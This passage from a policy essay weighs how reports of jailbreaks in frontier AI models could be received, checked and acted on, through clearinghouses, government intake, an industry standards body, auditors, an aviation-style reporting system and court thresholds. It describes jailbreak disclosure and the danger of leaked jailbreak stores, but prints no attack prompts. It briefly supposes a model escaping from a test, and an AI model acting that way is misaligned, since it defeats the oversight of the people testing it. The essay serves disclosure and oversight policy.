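| Publish just before the other company's launch | Made harder by the embargo, though the competitor still chooses when to report |
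| Look for flaws in only one company's models | Not prevented |
| Speak to officials directly | Not prevented |

Amazon did the last of these, and no reporting form applies to a call between a chief executive and officials. Participating developers could promise to wait for the clearinghouse's rating before approaching officials, but they would need an exception for attacks already in progress. The government reportedly suspected such an attack in June, so even a strict promise might not have delayed Amazon's call.

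The clearinghouse couldn't have stopped the government from acting early, either. Officials who already wanted to restrict Mythos might have sent the same letter on the day they received the notice.

### Objections and replies

The developers whose models the clearinghouse rates would fund its bounties, which is much the same conflict of interest that Irregular had. The clearinghouse could reduce this conflict by charging each developer a fee fixed in advance and publishing its statistics regardless of the results. Government funding would remove the dependence on developers, but governments have their own interests, as CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models showed. A mixture of developers' fees, public money and charitable grants might be safest, because no single funder could close the organisation by withdrawing.

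Gleave could benefit too, since FAR.AI would be an obvious candidate to do some of the clearinghouse's work. This is a reason to choose the testers through open competition, but it has little bearing on whether the clearinghouse is a good idea.

Leaks are a more serious objection. A store of working jailbreaks would be among the most attractive targets for hackers, and Longpre and colleagues list this among the risks of centralised reporting. FLARE-AI has no central store, but each report may end up in many inboxes, any of which could leak. The clearinghouse could send each developer only the details it needs and delete the most dangerous answers once specialists had judged them. It would still have to keep the prompts until it had checked the repairs. Some risk of leaks is probably worth accepting, because many jailbreakers already post their findings on social media, where attackers can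 read them immediately.

A coordinator could avoid delaying fixes by forwarding each report to the developer at once and checking it afterwards. OpenAI closed its part of the Hacktron flaw in 14 hours, and a coordinator that spent a week checking the report first would have held up that fix. A finder who knows that a flaw affects only one company, and can get an answer from it, should probably report it to that company directly. A coordinator is more useful when a flaw affects several companies, or when the developer doesn't reply or disputes the severity.

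Coordinators would find it harder to work fast enough when a government is involved. The White House acted within about a day of hearing from Jassy, too soon for a full assessment. In that time, a coordinator could perhaps have given a preliminary answer on whether the jailbreak worked and whether other models behaved the same way, while warning that the rating might change.

An embargo makes little sense for a flaw that nobody can fix. Google has argued that addressing jailbreaks takes long-term work by several kinds of specialists, which a deadline won't speed up. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks based on only a few examples. Both can be true, since a developer may quickly block one technique without fixing the underlying weakness.

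Transluce deals with part of this problem by treating something as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible, and by withholding details that would mainly help attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let finders describe a jailbreak in general terms after a reasonable period, without the full prompts or the harmful answers. But readers can't check a vague description, and a competitor could exploit that. Amodei's remark about DeepSeek and bioweapons was hard to evaluate for this reason. A coordinator that had repeated Anthropic's test could have confirmed or corrected the remark without publishing the questions.

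## Government intake of flaw reports and an industry standards body

A coordinator outside government can't stop a competitor from calling officials, so much depends on how they respond. When Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached the White House in June 2026, no office had the job of receiving and checking such reports.

### The Treasury's clearinghouse

President Trump had ordered something close to one on June 2. In section 2(d) of his executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he gave the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Bessent had to consult the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and is separate from CAISI.

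The clearinghouse is supposed to stop companies and agencies from scanning the same software twice, confirm the vulnerabilities they find, and get the most urgent ones fixed first. Joining is voluntary. Senator Mark Warner told Bessent the next day that a purely voluntary system would put banks and national security at risk, and that he had seen a stronger draft. Bessent replied that the only change was to shorten a deadline from 90 days to 30, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

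The clearinghouse opened on July 14, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had already begun taking in vulnerabilities from several industries. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, explains that Gold Eagle collects AI-generated vulnerability reports, sorts them with AI, and passes some to CERT/CC's website, VINCE, where they follow the usual procedure. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything.

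Section 2(d) refers only to "software vulnerabilities" and patches, and does not mention jailbreaks. The flaws that Fable 5 found in open-source code would qualify. The request "fix this code" probably would not, unless officials decided that any prompt with a harmful result counts as a vulnerability in the model. A developer that finds a jailbreak in a competitor's model today is therefore not much better off than Amazon was, and may still report it to whichever official it knows.

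In July the administration had not yet specified which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it in the Treasury, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. McDonald Hopkins' *Gold Eagle Initiative*, a law firm's note, adds that the public could not use it.

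It is hard to tell whether Gold Eagle works because the government does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how many led to a fix. Experts interviewed for Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the official promises were overblown, but that it could help organisations decide what to fix first. In October, so many vulnerabilities emerged that security staff called the month "Black October". In November, an internal NSA communications system went down while the agency was installing a fix for one of them, according to Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026). Gold Eagle did not prevent the strain, but nobody knows how much worse it would have been without the clearinghouse.

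The agencies behind Gold Eagle have staffing and security problems. CISA has lost more than 1,000 employees since the start of the Trump administration, by Mother Jones' count, and in October its head of vulnerability response announced that she was leaving (DiMolfetta (2026), *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*). Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported that in late November intruders hit a Treasury bureau that investigates financial crime. That doesn't mean they reached Gold Eagle, but a company with a dangerous flaw to report will notice that the attack was on Treasury.

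Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate. K&L Gates explains that a 2015 law can protect a company from lawsuits, antitrust claims and public records requests when it shares information about cyber threats with the government. But Congress had authorised those protections only until September 30, 2026, and a report that reaches officials through a university's website may not qualify. Exempting reports from public records requests would also keep outsiders from checking them for a pattern of abuse, as outsiders did with drug companies' petitions.

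### The process that CNAS proposed

CNAS designed its process for jailbreaks, which Gold Eagle leaves out. CAISI and the NSA would run it together:

1. They take in every new report of a jailbreak.
2. They reproduce the attack and try variations on it.
3. They run it against other developers' models.
4. They rate its severity.
5. They share the result with other parts of the government.
6. They decide how the public can learn of it without helping attackers.

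Officials would then choose a response to match the risk, from a repair to a ban. CNAS also lists helping the owners of a certain kind of system strengthen their defences if a jailbreak helps people attack it, which requires no change to the model. This would have been worth considering in June, when officials worried about banks.

CNAS also wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The meetings would give officials a sense of what is normal. An official who knows that testers find jailbreaks in nearly every model is less likely to treat one as an emergency.

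The proposal sets no deadline for any step, even though speed was the whole difficulty in June. It also doesn't require whoever reports a flaw to declare a commercial interest. The government would control publication, so a finder who thought officials were protecting a favoured company would have to defy them to say so.

The bigger problem is who would do the rating. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the order against Fable 5, and the NSA had reportedly been pushing for export controls before Amazon reported anything. Both have excellent technical staff, but neither was neutral about Anthropic's models, so a developer in Anthropic's position would probably ask for someone else to check the rating.

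### Why testing every model matters

An accurate report about one model can mislead officials who don't know how other models behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that testers set 100 hacking tasks that safeguards should block, and that attackers can already do 40 of them with ordinary tools.

| | If the flaw is shared | If the flaw is special |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 40 | 40 |
| Accused model, jailbroken | 45 | 80 |
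| Another developer's model, same jailbreak | 44 | 44 |
| Reporter's own model, same jailbreak | 43 | 43 |
| What attackers lose if the accused model is withdrawn | 1 task | 36 tasks |

In both cases, the competitor could send officials the same honest report, describing a jailbreak and some dangerous things the model did. Withdrawing the model makes sense only in the second case. In the first, it would barely inconvenience attackers and would send customers to other companies, perhaps including the competitor that sent the report.

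Universal testing also gives a company less to gain from singling out a competitor, since officials will try the same jailbreak on the company's own model within days. Companies whose models share a flaw might then choose not to report it, but officials could make this less likely by giving every affected developer the same embargo period before publishing any results.

CAISI could do this testing now. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements with CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and CAISI could buy access to Amazon's models like any other customer. In a real dispute, the comparison should include the reporter's best model even if the reporter objects.

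### Hassabis's standards body

On July 14, the day Gold Eagle opened, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body to set standards for frontier AI. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA is a private non-profit that is funded by its members' fees, writes and enforces rules for them, and answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

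Developers would give the new body their models 30 days before launch. If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown across the industry, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026). Hassabis had already briefed the Trump administration, other developers and European officials, and wanted the body running before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

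The plan advanced quickly. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, cites a Bloomberg report that three days later the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Bessent had helped develop. But Hassabis had stepped down as Google DeepMind's chief executive by early August, and there was no sign of a working body by early December.

The plan deals mainly with testing before release, while competitors tend to find flaws afterwards. A standards body could still take their reports, and unlike CERT/CC, it could make rules for its members. It could require a member to report a flaw to the body before going to officials, to reveal how its own model did on the same test, and to wait for a rating. FINRA can fine brokers who break its rules, and an AI version could fine a developer that leaked a competitor's jailbreak.

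FINRA would be harder to copy than it looks. It has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single broker can threaten its budget. Six frontier developers paying equal fees would each supply about 17% of the budget, and one that disliked a ruling could seriously reduce the body's funding by leaving. FINRA also fills most seats on its disciplinary panels with people from the securities industry. In AI, a panel judging a jailbreak of one developer's model might consist of people who recently worked for that developer's closest competitors.

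The courts may also limit such a body. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC could review the decision. A private body that could keep an AI model off the market would probably need the same kind of government review, which would bring back the delay and politics the body was meant to avoid. Its power to coordinate a slowdown would also raise antitrust questions.

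### Auditors under the White House accord

The administration settled for a looser agreement in September, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI). Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the work. The accord creates no legal requirements. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

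The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). They set no date for the auditors to finish. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government won't appoint a common auditor or require a particular testing method. Two auditors could therefore examine similar safeguards and reach different verdicts.

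These auditors will check the developer that hires them, and they have no duty to receive reports from competitors. But an auditor with access to a developer's records could check whether it answered outside reports promptly, and whether it publicised a flaw in a competitor's model without disclosing that it had found the same flaw in its own. The companies haven't promised audits of this kind. Amazon did not sign the accord, so an audit wouldn't have covered its side of the Fable 5 dispute.

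| Arrangement | Who would pay | Who would do the checking | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | The federal government, from existing resources | Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon, with some reports going to CERT/CC | The administration also has political interests |
| CNAS process | Presumably the federal government | CAISI and the NSA | Both agencies have a stake in how the government treats AI models |
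| Hassabis's body | AI developers | Its own staff, whom it would have to recruit | A few large members pay for everything |
| Accord auditors | The company under audit | A firm that the company chooses | A harsh auditor may lose the customer |

Qualified staff may be harder to find than money. The people best able to judge a jailbreak mostly work for frontier developers, used to work for them, or hope to. A standards body could pay closer to industry salaries than CAISI can, but it would recruit from the companies it judged. A waiting period before testers handle a former employer's model would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also make testers even harder to find.

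### The aviation precedent

Airlines have also failed to share safety warnings with each other. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots.

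The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting scheme in 1975. It soon recognised that pilots would be reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so it asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. The FAA pays for most of it but doesn't see who filed a report:

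1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA an account of what went wrong.
2. Analysts read it, and may phone the reporter for details.
3. NASA removes names and other identifying details and returns the identification slip to the reporter as proof of filing.
4. If the danger is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without identifying the reporter.
5. NASA adds some of the reports to a public database.

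A reporter who broke a rule gets limited protection. The FAA can still find that a violation took place, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person filed within ten days and the violation was accidental. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or lack of competence, and it doesn't apply to people with another violation in the previous five years. NASA passes information about crimes and accidents to the authorities.

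The system receives about 100,000 reports in a normal year and has received roughly two million in total, so pilots evidently trust it. But reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs, and people who fear a penalty have an extra reason to file. NASA doesn't investigate most reports, and it can't ask reporters for more detail once it has removed their names. It also can't make the FAA act. Pilots had used the system for years to report close calls with helicopters near Washington's Reagan airport before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

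NASA could receive safety reports on the regulator's behalf because it had plenty of aviation expertise and no power to punish anyone. CERT/CC is the closest equivalent in AI. The research centre it belongs to must avoid conflicts of interest and generally can't compete with private companies, as K&L Gates explains. However, CERT/CC would need many more people who understand jailbreaks.

The comparison with aviation incident reporting works best when a developer reports its own failure, such as a model that escaped from a test. Limited protection from penalties could encourage the developer to come forward early, and removing names from reports, as NASA does, would let competitors learn from the failure. A developer that reports a flaw in a competitor's model has broken no rule and needs no immunity, and officials ought to know that the report came from a competitor. An AI version should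 therefore keep a developer's identity confidential when it reports its own failure, but tell officials when a report comes from a competitor.

### What the government must prove before it blocks a model

In June the Commerce Department used an export-control letter, which required neither a judge's approval nor published evidence. Trump's executive order, signed ten days earlier, contains a clause against mandatory licensing of AI models, but the clause probably gave Anthropic no defence. It only prevents anyone from reading a licensing power into the order's section on frontier models, and doesn't take away powers the department already had.

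Anthropic's own proposal would make it much harder for the government to block a model. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates thought the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress.

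That is in tension with what Anthropic's chief executive wanted in July, a federal agency that could block a model's release "from Day 1", in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). An agency that must first persuade a judge has less power than one that can act and let the company appeal.

American law uses both approaches for other dangerous products:

| Power | What officials must show | When the company gets a hearing |
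|---|---|---|
| Export-control letter, as used on Fable 5 | A national security reason, in the Commerce Department's own judgment | Afterwards, if someone sues |
| Anthropic's bill | An imminent catastrophic risk | Before a court blocks the model |
| Court action against a consumer product | An imminent and unreasonable risk of death, serious illness or severe injury | In court, usually before the order |
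| Suspension of a medicine by the health secretary | An imminent hazard to public health | Promptly after the suspension |

Amazon's findings alone would almost certainly have failed the test in Anthropic's bill, since they involved known and planted vulnerabilities. Solid evidence that a group linked to China was using the jailbreak might have passed. The court could have acted quickly, because federal judges can issue a temporary order within hours. They can also review classified evidence in private.

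The word "imminent" is a problem because a jailbreak that lets amateurs attack power grids may harm nobody for months and then harm many people in a day. If a judge reads the word strictly, the government could have to wait until it sees an attack, and by then the developer might want to take the model down anyway. "Catastrophic" would also exclude serious flaws that fall short of a disaster, including most of the jailbreaks competitors are likely to find.

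### Political favour and slow action

An administration can abuse a low threshold by seizing on a weak report about a company it dislikes, as Anthropic's supporters believe happened in June, or by ignoring a strong report about a company it likes. Ignoring a report is harder to challenge, because a company can sue over an order but the public usually can't sue over officials' failure to follow up.

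*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes critics' fear that the government's unpublished framework for testing frontier models lets it quietly decide which companies get a head start. Without access to the rules, outsiders can't tell whether officials applied them equally.

A slow regulator can be just as dangerous, and closeness to industry can cause the delay. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft within a day and European regulators did so within two. The FAA waited until the third day, saying it lacked the data to justify acting sooner. An industry body might be even slower if the reported flaw were in a model made by one of its largest funders.

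A government could act quickly without unlimited discretion by weighing the expected harm from a jailbreak against the harm from restricting the model. Suppose that a restriction does 1 unit of harm a day to the model's developer and customers, and that a dangerous jailbreak would do an average of 20. A restriction that stops the jailbreak's harm is then worthwhile if the chance that the jailbreak is dangerous is above 1 in 20. A credible company's unverified report might justify a restriction for a day or two. If testers then try the jailbreak on difficult software and on other companies' models, and the chance drops to 1 in 50, the government should lift the restriction at once.

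The evidence needed to start a restriction can be fairly weak if extending it requires much stronger evidence. A law could let the government restrict a model for, say, seven days based on a jailbreak that CAISI has reproduced, and require a judge's approval for any extension. CAISI would have to give the judge its results for every comparable model, including the reporter's. Under that rule, the government would have had to justify the Fable 5 order in court by June 19, instead of keeping it in place until June 30 without a public explanation.

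Even with the limit, a determined administration could find a new pretext every week, and seven days off the market would still harm the developer. The limit also doesn't address reports that officials choose to ignore. To make such inaction visible, the body that receives reports could publish how many it had passed to the government about each developer's models, how severe they were and how long officials took to respond. NASA can tell the public about a danger even when the FAA does nothing, and this body would need the same freedom.
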